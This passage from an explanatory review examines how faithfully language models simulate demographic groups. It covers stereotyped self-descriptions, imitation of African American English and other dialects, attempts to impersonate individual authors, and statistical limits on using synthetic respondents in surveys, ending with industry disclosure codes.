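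### Flattering stereotypes

The simplest open question is a request for a self-description. The answers show which words a model associates with a group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-4 and an aligned version of GPT-3.5 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." and collected 2,700 self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender.

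The title refers to the linguistic idea that people often treat one category as the default and leave it unmentioned, but mark departures from it. For example, a news report might give a person's race only if the person is not white. The researchers took white people and men as the defaults for American English and looked for words significantly more common in the self-descriptions of other groups. For Black women, a word had to distinguish their descriptions from those of white people and also from those of men.

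| Group | Some distinguishing words in GPT-4's descriptions |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, blonde, fair, freckles |
| Black women | strength, resilience, crown, beautiful |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, golden |
| Middle Eastern people | headscarf, religious, traditional, flowing |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, rhythm, caramel |
| Non-binary people | identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

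The words for white people, the comparison group, mostly describe hair, eyes and skin. The lists for several other groups also include words about culture, religion or a struggle with social expectations. "Resilient" and "resilience" appear mainly in descriptions of women of colour, especially Black women.

Hardly any of this is hostile. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky argue that favourable words can still reduce a group to a single story, such as that of the strong Black woman who overcomes everything. They suspect that training against offensive output may have removed insults but left such compliments. They couldn't check this because OpenAI had not published enough about its methods.

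The researchers could compare the models' descriptions of Black and white people with human ones from an earlier experiment, in which Black and white Americans described themselves and also imagined themselves as members of the other race. Among the participants, white people who imagined being Black used the most stereotypes. The models' descriptions contained a higher share of words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the human ones did. But people used a wider variety of stereotypes, while the models used only favourable ones such as "tall" and "athletic", and never words such as "lazy" or "violent".

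Such lists are crude. GPT-3.5's white personas used more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because it also described white men as tall and athletic. The list also lacked "resilience", which is why the researchers compared the groups' vocabularies directly. That comparison had no human texts for Asian, Latina, Middle Eastern or non-binary people, so it could not show whether members of these groups also stress culture or identity when they describe themselves.

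The self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected from real people suggest that most do not describe themselves as the models' personas do. Compared with white participants, Hispanic participants stood out for words such as "technical", "science" and "god", whereas the models' Hispanic personas stood out for "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots". Asian participants stood out for "math", "anime" and "games", and the models' Asian personas for "immigrant", "kimchi" and "San Francisco". Some of the real words also fit stereotypes, so a portrayal without any stereotypical words would be inaccurate too. The models' descriptions were more positive, with an average sentiment of 0.81 for Hispanic personas compared with 0.48 for real Hispanic participants. Race remained prominent in the models' descriptions even when the prompt included a person's job and relationship status.

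*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for five models. Among racial and ethnic groups, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to use the most distinguishing words and to vary the least. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. Switching to Spanish for an English-speaking reader would make an impersonation stand out, even though many real Hispanic Americans speak Spanish.

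Models that describe a group flatteringly may still rate it less favourably than people do. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared how 193 people and five open models stereotyped 50 groups, each defined by several characteristics. The models rated marginalised groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively.

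The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the baseline. That baseline, about 0.32, reflects how much people's own ratings differ from one trait to another. The researchers also compared how well each model matched people in different subgroups, and counted a ratio below four-fifths as unequal. All five models fell below that threshold for disability, race, nationality, language and social class.

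In this study the models simulated people judging a group, not members of it. The human ratings may also be kinder than the participants' real opinions, since people can be reluctant to rate a marginalised group low, and this would make the models look harsher by comparison than they are. Still, a model's admiring self-descriptions as a group member don't show that its simulated respondents will judge that group favourably.

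### Would newer models do better?

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would not easily overcome misportrayal and flattening if developers kept training them on online text in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the full experiment, with both group members and imitators, on newer models. The closest later study is by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who last ran their models in May 2025. They found that flattening persisted, but their study did not include imitations by outsiders, so it cannot show whether misportrayal also persisted.

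More recent evidence on stereotypes comes from *StereoTales*, a 2026 project by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. In it, 23 frontier models wrote more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages. The researchers classed over 1,500 statistically significant links between demographic traits as stereotypes, and every model produced some that human judges considered harmful. Because the stories are about invented characters, they show that newer models still make these associations, but not how those models answer as a member of a group.

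The prediction is weaker for flattening than for misportrayal, because the training objective that Wang and colleagues blame for flattening does not penalise variety. Flattening has lasted through several generations of models, but that does not mean it must continue.

Misportrayal is harder to fix because it comes from a shortage of text whose authors are known. A stronger model might still make better use of indirect clues, as the gains from names suggest. The prediction also explicitly excludes models trained on data that link authors to their texts.

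Including interviews in the prompt supplies that link, but Park and colleagues tested this approach with survey questions and economic games. Those tests cannot show whether a model would also explain its answers as the participants do.

Testing current models directly would be expensive. Wang and colleagues published their models' answers but had promised to keep the participants' answers private, so another team would have to recruit new group members and imitators for each identity. That team would also need a better way to stop participants from using chatbots.

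## Dialect and writing style

A model can match a group's opinions without sounding like its members, and vice versa. African American English is useful for testing voice separately from opinion, because researchers have asked its speakers to judge models' attempts at it and have counted its grammatical features in model-written text.

### Two features of African American English

The dialect has several names. The researchers who searched training data for it preferred "African American Language". *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 80% of African Americans speak it. Many speakers also use mainstream English, especially at work or school, where the dialect can expose them to discrimination.

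An imitator can get the dialect's grammar wrong. In "she be working late", "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she often works late, not that she is working late now. Someone who replaces every "is" with "be" will therefore make mistakes. "Done" before a verb, as in "I done finished my homework", stresses that an action is complete.

Because people mostly speak the dialect rather than write it, an imitator also has to decide how to spell it. Finch and colleagues had three families of models translate chatbot replies into the dialect at three strengths. The most common changes were respellings that suggest pronunciation, such as "han'" for "hand", with more than three per reply at the highest strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most changes to grammar, nearly two per reply at the two higher strengths.

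### How speakers rated the models

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continue the openings of real interviews and tweets. The interviews came from a public collection of recorded conversations with Black Americans. The prompts asked for African American English and included two to five real examples of it. Without examples, the models refused, ignored the instruction or wrote something that did not fit the conversation.

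The researchers then recruited 228 Black Americans to rate the continuations, without knowing which came from models and which from the original speakers. The raters marked their agreement with six statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table gives the average ratings of the interview continuations on four of these statements.

| Statement about the text | Real speakers | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
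|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of the dialect | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A Black American would say it | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| It makes fun of how some Black Americans speak | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| It would offend me coming from a chatbot | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' text was about as authentic as the transcripts. On the first two statements the models scored higher than the people, and GPT-4o-mini's lead was statistically significant on both. Higher scores are not necessarily a success because, as the researchers point out, text with more of the dialect than real speakers use may strike some speakers as excessive. The transcripts were also at a disadvantage because they contained notes on things like laughter, which could make them look odd.

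For tweets, raters tended to disagree that the real ones contained the dialect (−0.57) or sounded like a Black American (−0.30), but they agreed that GPT-4o-mini's continuations did both (0.99 and 0.79). Many of the real tweets may have had little dialect in them, or readers may expect more of it than people use online. Either way, the real tweets are a poor standard of authenticity. Llama 3 did worst on tweets. Raters slightly agreed that its tweets made fun of Black speech (0.14), though they clearly disagreed that the real ones did (−0.79).

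Some individual texts were also rated poorly despite good averages. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage was mocking. It was full of respellings, such as "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?" Another rater also strongly agreed that a Llama 3 answer was mocking. It praised a school for "resilience", a word that models also overuse when they describe Black women.

### When people want a model to use the dialect

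Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a model to write in African American English. The scenarios included assistants for work and personal tasks, a customer service chatbot, a teaching avatar, and software that completes emails or text messages. Most participants wanted either mainstream English or a setting that let them choose. They preferred mainstream English for formal uses such as email and were more open to the dialect in casual ones. For text messages, more accepted software that automatically matched the way they wrote. None of the scenarios involved someone else using a model to pass as Black.

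Speakers of a dialect may dislike a machine using it even when they recognise it. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) asked 498 speakers of African American English to answer hard questions about two short videos. An AI assistant offered suggestions in mainstream English for one video and in the dialect for the other. GPT-4 had written the dialect phrases in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four out of five people identified as African American English.

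Participants trusted the mainstream assistant more, found it less frustrating and followed its suggestions slightly more often. One wrote that the other assistant "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of an AI using such language, especially if the person programming it was not Black. A reader who thinks a person wrote the text would not have that objection, so these results can't show how well the same phrases would work in covert impersonation.

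The researchers ran the same test with 487 people who use queer slang. These participants had no clear preference between the two assistants. They found the one that used slang more frustrating, but it also felt more like dealing with somebody. Some complained that nobody uses slang that constantly.

African American English may work better in spoken chatbots than in text ones. Finch and colleagues found that text chatbots using the dialect often did worse with its speakers than chatbots using standard English. Spoken chatbots did better when they had an African American voice and used the dialect lightly.

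### Counting the grammar

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used software to count seven grammatical features rather than relying on raters, who respond to whatever they happen to notice. The features were habitual "be", "done", "ain't", a missing "is" or "are", negatives that reinforce each other ("I don't never have no problems"), double comparatives ("more happier") and paired modal verbs ("might can").

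The human texts were 272 interviews from the collection that Sandoval and colleagues used, and about 110,000 tweets that probably contained the dialect. GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 8B, each wrote 1,000 interviews and a large set of tweets. The next table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contained each of four features.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
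|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Reinforcing negatives, interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Done", interviews | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Reinforcing negatives, tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| "Done", tweets | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

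The models usually used these features less than people did. In the interviews, GPT-4o-mini almost never wrote "ain't", but Gemma 2 used it three times as often as the real speakers. In the tweets, GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did.

The models also used dialect features in different places than real speakers did. Real speakers in the interviews often said "he ain't" and "she ain't". None of the three models produced either phrase, although Gemma 2's interviews contained "ain't" in roughly 1,500 sentences. Gemma 2 used "ain't" after "it" about eight times as often as people did, perhaps in stock phrases.

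These counts are rough. The software was right about 96% to 100% of a small set of sentences that the researchers checked by hand, depending on the feature, but high accuracy is not very informative for rare features. Habitual "be" occurs in 0.3% of the real interview sentences, so a program that never detected it would be right 99.7% of the time on similar text. According to the software, GPT-4o-mini left out "is" or "are" in 6% of its interview sentences, nearly twice the human rate. This is surprising for a model that avoided "ain't", and some of the apparent omissions may be software errors, since the software misjudged 4% of the checked sentences for this feature. The counts of "ain't" are more trustworthy because a program can easily find that word.

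Dunlap and McCoy also read ten of each model's interviews. Many described an absent father, poverty, gangs, or an escape from the neighbourhood through basketball or the army. Some expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The same phrases recurred across the interviews. The tweets they read were mostly free of such stereotypes. Thirty interviews are a small sample, and the researchers did not report how often the real speakers mentioned the same subjects.

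The stories were also fairly positive about these hardships. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment of a sentence was 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.14 for the real speakers and 0.15 and 0.16 for the other two models. Models' flattering descriptions of themselves follow a similar pattern.

### Why the ratings and the counts differ

Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, but its dialect looked authentic in one and inaccurate in the other. Differences between the prompts probably explain more of this than differences between the models tested. Sandoval and colleagues asked for the dialect and supplied real examples and the start of a real conversation. Dunlap and McCoy's interview prompt told the model to be an African American man or woman from a particular city and to speak naturally, but it did not mention the dialect. Their tweet prompt did mention it, and GPT-4o-mini used "ain't"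 in 116 sentences per 10,000, compared with 1 in the interviews. Among people, the rate was only three times as high in tweets as in interviews.

An ordinary identity prompt may therefore produce a Black speaker who uses little of the dialect. A single text like this would not stand out as simulated, since many Black Americans write that way in some settings. Sandoval and colleagues' raters slightly agreed (0.15) that a Black American would say what was said in a set of public radio interviews in mainstream English. But if a thousand simulated interviews contained hardly any "ain't", the set would not match a thousand real interviews.

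The studies also measured different things: the ratings test whether a single passage is plausible, while the counts test whether features of the dialect appear as often as they do in real use. A rater can be persuaded by a passage's slang, spelling or subject, none of which the software counted, and cannot tell from one passage whether "be" appears too rarely across thousands of sentences. The raters were Black Americans who knew the dialect, so their approval is better evidence of plausibility than outsiders' approval would be.

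### Other varieties of English

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria, Ireland, Jamaica and Singapore. The models replied to informal messages by native speakers, and other native speakers rated the replies. Without instructions about style, GPT-3.5 mostly answered in standard English. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of American messages, 16% of those in Indian messages and 2% of those in Jamaican ones.

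Raters judged GPT-3.5's replies 9% more stereotyped when it was told to match the writer's style. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed a better understanding of the message, but were another 18% more stereotyped. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was largest for standard American and British English, at 39%, so the models exaggerated standard varieties as well as less common ones.

Individual reactions differed widely. A Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was "responding like people like me", while a Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply embarrassing. Both models are now old. Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, so their English may differ from that spoken in Lagos or Singapore.

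Models sometimes rely heavily on a few stock phrases to imitate a dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) describes generated text that used "Wah gwaan" to signal Jamaican English and "Blimey mate" to signal British English, along with changes to spelling and grammar. The researchers, who are native speakers of the dialects they tested, still considered most of the results reasonable. None of these studies tested whether a model can write like a teenager, a pensioner or someone who learned English as an adult.

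### Imitating one particular writer

A dialect can have millions of speakers, and a text can pass as the work of a speaker if it resembles the writing of any of them. To pass as the work of a named person, it has to reproduce that person's writing habits, and an investigator can compare it with what the person wrote.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts a murder case that shows how hard it is to imitate another person's writing style. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists found that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

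Zeng and Nini tested whether GPT-4o could do better, using emails, text messages and tweets by real people. They gave the model samples of one person's writing and had it rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. Their four prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on the best.

They then ran six methods of authorship verification, which estimate whether two texts have the same author. Each method produced a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed similarity if one person wrote both texts, divided by its probability if different people did. The researchers reported the logarithm of this ratio, so a positive score favours the same author and a negative score favours different authors. Most scores for the imitations were negative in all three kinds of writing, and the elaborate prompts did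 not consistently improve them. Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people.

In December 2025 and January 2026, Gupta and Ishihara tested six models newer than GPT-4o for *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). Each model read three Amazon reviews by the same customer, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product in that customer's style. Each model did this for 100 customers, with two sets of reviews and two prompts per customer, for a total of 400 imitations per model.

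The study measured the distance between texts with embeddings designed to capture writing style rather than subject. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A model's imitation of a customer passed if its distance from that customer's real reviews was below 0.265, the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of pairs. The pass rate was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. For every model except Gemini, the imitations were on average at least as far from the customer's writing as a stranger's reviews would be.

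Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Across the 100 customers, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to sentences in the samples, and 690 even when it was instructed not to copy. Only 58 sentences matched between the customers' own two sets of reviews. Anyone relying on a style score alone would have mistaken this copying for skill at imitation.

Neither study asked people to judge the imitations. Both teams warn that a text can fail these tests and still deceive a relative or colleague, as Starbuck's emails did for years.

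Verification also needs genuine writing by the supposed author, which does not exist for an invented Black woman or retired veteran. An investigator could instead look for signs that a model wrote the text. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in the reviews to identify whether a person or one of the six models wrote each review. It was right about 87% of the time, and it recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Because it was trained on other reviews by the same six models, it might do less well with a model not in its training data.

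## What the measured fidelity supports in research

For most research, a model's answers are good enough if the researcher's conclusion also holds for people, whether or not a reader could tell that a model wrote them. Some conclusions need much less fidelity than others. A team checking whether a survey question is confusing needs only a few plausible misreadings of it, while reporting how many blind Americans support a policy requires the right percentage.

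### Four reasons to name a group

Wang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers and the services of several companies, and found four reasons for giving a model a demographic identity. Each makes different demands on the answers:

| Reason | Example | What the answers must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent: only members can answer from experience | What is it like to be a woman in the technology industry? | What members say about themselves, and how much they differ |
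| Relevant: identity influences the answer | What do you think about immigration? | The group's distribution of opinion, and how it differs from other groups' |
| Subjective: people judge the same thing differently | Is this comment offensive? | The group's usual judgement, and how often its members disagree |
| Coverage: a wider range of answers is useful | What could go wrong with this app? | Nothing about the group |

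Wang and colleagues object most to replacing people on contingent questions, where an answer's authority depends on who gives it. They object less to using models for subjective tasks, such as labelling a dataset too large for people to label affordably, because they found no misportrayal there. That may be too lenient, since in tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, identity prompts moved aligned models' offensiveness ratings further from those of Black raters. A team that uses a model for such labels would benefit from also having members of the impersonated group label a sample.

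### Widening the range of ideas

Coverage requires the least fidelity of the four. A company testing an app wants to find as many problems as possible, so a simulated user that spots a real one is useful even if no member of the named group would have mentioned it.

But a researcher who wants a wide range of answers has little reason to name a demographic group. In the free-text tests by Wang and colleagues, every model could produce its widest range of answers without demographic identities, usually when given descriptions of random people. Star signs and personality types also did well on one model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from varying the prompt rather than from what the model knows about the people described.

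Demographic prompts also have a drawback, because they treat identity as the reason people answer differently. When GPT-4 was prompted to answer as a Black woman, it opened some answers with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey", and as a white man it opened some with "Hey buddy". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may foresee different harms, but if a team wants those insights, identity is relevant to the question and the model has to represent the group accurately. A model simulating a blind tester, for example, might comment on the colour of the buttons and miss a fault that anyone using a screen reader would notice at once.

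### Pilot studies and new hypotheses

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where a mistake does less harm than in a final study. They point out that human data is also flawed, since samples are expensive and often unrepresentative. They list five problems with simulations: too little variety, bias about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike processes, and poor performance in new situations. They consider all five tractable. They note that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies, such as interviews, further training, or asking the model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a role.

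Some of the best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite comes from a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the experiments' effects correlated at 0.91 with the real effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. But laypeople's predictions reached 0.84, which means many of the results were not hard to guess. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found difficult to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

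Piloting a questionnaire on simulated respondents requires little fidelity if the aim is to find ambiguous wording, missing answer options or faulty branching. The researcher can check each suspected problem by rereading the questionnaire, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A pilot that finds no problems is less informative. Simulated respondents do not get tired or bored, for example, so they cannot show that a questionnaire is too long. Using the pilot to choose a sample size is riskier, because the calculation depends on how much answers vary. In the earlier example with ChatGPT's ratings of social groups, a researcher who relied on the simulated answers would have recruited about a tenth of the people needed.

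Simulations could also help researchers choose which hypotheses to test on people, an approach that Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people.

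Suppose that 10 of 100 hypotheses are true. At those rates, a simulation would support about 8 of the 10 true ones and 75 of the 90 false ones, so a supported hypothesis would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. This is a rough illustration, because both rates are the highest for any model and a non-significant result does not prove that an effect is absent. Still, it shows why researchers should not filter hypotheses by statistical significance in a simulation. Ranking them by simulated effect size may work better, since simulated and real effect sizes are correlated.

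Simulations are still less reliable for small effects, which are common in social science. In another set of four experiments, simulations got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and the two errors were among the smaller effects. Simulations also do worse on questions about identity. In the work by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

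### Filling in small subgroups

A national survey may include only a handful of people from a particular group. Survey statisticians already have a method for this problem, called partial pooling. Simulating more members of the group also looks like a cheap way to enlarge the sample. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared the two, and registered the methods and the rules for judging them beforehand.

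Partial pooling estimates all the groups together, using data from each to improve the estimates for the others. Suppose a survey reaches only two men in their seventies, and both use YouTube. Based on those two alone, the estimate for men in their seventies would be 100%. A partial-pooling model moves that estimate towards the rates among other men and other age groups, by a lot if the group has two respondents and very little if it has two hundred.

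Kim used a Korean household survey with 8,675 respondents in 2024 to estimate what share of each of 14 groups, defined by sex and age, used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. Each method received a random sample of 50 to 800 respondents, and Kim repeated the draw 200 times. Kim treated the full survey's results as the correct answers. Two language models, Google's Gemini and a Korean model, EXAONE, generated the simulated respondents.

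Partial pooling had an average error of 8.8 percentage points with 50 respondents and 3.0 with 800. With 100 respondents, it was about as accurate as calculating each group's percentage directly from 384 respondents. Simulated answers corrected using the real respondents were about as useful as partial pooling when there were 50 real respondents. By 400, they were less accurate than percentages calculated directly from the real respondents.

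Simulations should be most useful for a group that the survey missed entirely, so Kim also removed each group in turn. The table shows the average error for the missing group when the sample had 50 respondents.

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Partial pooling with Gemini's answers as a covariate | 8.3 |
| EXAONE's answers, corrected | 9.5 |
| A more elaborate partial-pooling model | 9.9 |
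| Partial pooling with EXAONE's answers as a covariate | 10.3 |
| Partial pooling | 11.1 |
| EXAONE's answers, uncorrected | 14.4 |

Across all sample sizes, Kim registered 40 comparisons between simulations and statistical models on missing groups. The simulations did better in 10 and worse in 22, and the other 8 were inconclusive. In all 10 that favored the simulations, the statistical model was a simpler one that ignores age and sex. With 50 respondents, EXAONE's corrected answers beat partial pooling in 92.5% of the draws, but the registered rule required 97.5%. With 400 or more respondents, partial pooling was clearly better.

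The simulations were more useful as a covariate, a piece of information that a statistical model can take into account, like a person's age. Gemini might overestimate how many people use a service and still be right that young men use it more than older women. The partial-pooling model estimates from the real respondents' answers how much weight to give that pattern. Adding Gemini's answers reduced the error for missing groups by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and 0.9 with 800. Adding EXAONE's reduced it by less than a point. Kim devised this combination after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

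One failure was predictable because the collection of personas contained nobody under 19. Its "teenagers" were all 19, while the survey's were aged 10 to 19, and the simulated answers were closer to those of real 19-year-olds than to those of teenagers as a whole. Researchers can check for such gaps before starting.

The previous year's survey was more accurate than any of these methods when the new sample was small. Its results were off by 3.7 points on average, which beat partial pooling with up to 200 new respondents. That survey had 9,699 participants, but using such data costs nothing extra where it already exists.

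Kim's results concern media use in one country, and results for opinions may differ. Partial pooling also assumes that a group resembles others in ways the model can describe, so it could give inaccurate estimates for a group with unusual views. It was also overconfident, as its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time when no group was missing.

### What replacement would have to show

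Researchers who want to replace human participants with a language model usually show that it reproduces some human results, then use it on questions that nobody has put to people, or suggest that others could. Hullman and colleagues argue that matching some human results is not enough. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions for treating simulated answers as if they came from people.

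One condition is that the model's training data did not include the study materials, so its answers cannot come from memory. Researchers therefore need a model with documented training data or a study newer than the model. Of the 53 comparisons between people and models that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only three used data that could not have been in the model's training set.

The other condition is that the model's errors do not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Small errors can still do so if they differ between groups. If supporters of two parties give $50 and $40 to charity on average, and a model puts the figures at $52 and $38, the gap is 40% too large. In a simple regression on a characteristic Z, such as party, the error in the estimated effect is

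Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z),

where ε is the model's error for each person. Any error that varies with party, race or age therefore distorts the comparison between those groups. In one example that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%.

Models did not meet this condition in the survey comparisons, where they exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans. To show that a model meets it on a new question, a researcher would need people's answers to that question, and would then have little reason to simulate them.

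Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration instead, which uses a smaller set of human answers to correct a larger set of simulated ones. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

Ȳ − λ(f̄ₕ − f̄ₛ).

Here Ȳ is the average human answer, f̄ₕ is the model's average prediction for those same people, f̄ₛ is its average prediction for a larger set of people from the same population, and λ is the weight given to the model. Suppose 52% of 500 participants support a policy, and the model predicts 60% for them and 63% for 10,000 others. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 63), or 55%. This cancels out the model's 8-point overestimate of support. If the predictions are useless, the method sets λ near zero and relies on the human answers.

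The benefit of adding simulated answers to a human sample depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If ρ is the correlation between its predictions and people's answers, even an unlimited number of simulated answers can make the human sample only as informative as one 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large. A correlation of 0.5 could increase the effective sample size by at most a third, and doubling it would take a correlation of about 0.71. Actual gains have been much smaller. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, the effective sample size grew by up to 14%. Better models could increase these gains, but people's answers are partly unpredictable, and many people answer the same question differently on different days.

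Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, propose building this kind of checking into a long-running survey. Each participant would answer only some of the questions, and a model would fill in the rest. The questions would rotate, so researchers could later compare the model's guesses with the same person's answers. In their pilot survey of 1,201 people in Germany, 69% said they would probably join such a panel, compared with 83% for an ordinary one. Those willing to join had more positive attitudes towards AI, so the people whose answers are used to correct the model might be unrepresentative.

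### Commercial use and disclosure rules

Companies are already using simulated people in place of human respondents, although these questions are unsettled. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) describes an Axios report that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem. The Axios article read like an ordinary poll report, but Aaru, the company that produced the figures, had interviewed only simulated people. The survey company Qualtrics lets clients combine human and simulated panels, and Simile, which builds systems to predict human behaviour, raised $100 million in February 2026. Political campaigns are another potential market, and Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026) discusses focus groups of simulated voters.

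The results vary with the task. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs that compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 people across 57 surveys about personal-care products. The simulations reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys, but the study measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

Political tests have been less encouraging. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that simulated data missed the winning margin in 14 US Senate races by 8.3 points, while polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The Pew Research Center also found that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially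 large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls to forecast elections, excludes any poll with simulated respondents. It does so partly because averaging helps when pollsters make different mistakes, whereas simulations tend to make the same ones, and because generating 50,000 simulated respondents instead of 500 adds no information about the public.

In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its code of ethics to regulate how researchers present such data. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves the words "participant" and "respondent" for human beings, and researchers may not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must disclose how they generated simulated answers, how many human answers they collected and at what stage anyone checked the AI's output. If a sample mixes people and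 simulations, they must say so.

ESOMAR, an industry association, requires its members to follow a separate international code for market research. The code's 2025 edition sets out responsibilities for synthetic data and synthetic personas, Daily Research News Online reports. The Insights Association's *Code in Action* warns that participants may not expect their answers to help create simulated respondents, and advises researchers to explain this use when they ask for consent.

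### Objections that would survive perfect fidelity

If a model could reproduce any group's answers exactly, including the disagreements within it, many of the objections to simulated participants would disappear. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes limitations that engineers could fix from those that follow from what a model is. An earlier version, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024), sets out the argument at length.

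Two of the six fallacies are mistaking word prediction for human intelligence and treating a model as an average human. Neither would matter to a pollster with a perfect simulation, who needs correct answers, not a humanlike mind. A third is assuming that a model that gives the same answers as people must reach them in the same way. This would be a fallacy even if the simulation were perfect, because different mechanisms can produce the same result, as when a digital and a mechanical clock show the same time. It matters to a psychologist who wants to explain a decision, but not to a company that only wants to predict it.

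The fourth fallacy is to attribute beliefs or feelings to the model, which is an error of interpretation however accurate the model is. The fifth is to treat an identity as a fixed set of traits. Lin recommends fuller personas, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion, but concedes that they may reflect the researcher's idea of what matters about a person. A perfect simulation would not stereotype a group, but a researcher could still choose the wrong identities to compare.

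The sixth fallacy is to substitute a model's answers for human evidence. Lin argues that researchers need human data to know whether the answers are right, and that answers that match today may not match later, because opinions change. Even if a model were perfectly accurate, researchers might therefore not be justified in relying on it. This seems to be the most serious practical objection, but it supports regularly checking models against samples of people more than it supports banning simulation.

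FiftyPlusOne also objects that polling means asking people what they think, which even an accurate prediction does not do. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, similarly distinguishes measuring opinion from forecasting a result. A forecaster doesn't need to talk to voters if a model predicts the vote better. But if polls are meant partly to give citizens a say between elections, a simulation fails to do that even when it gets every percentage right.

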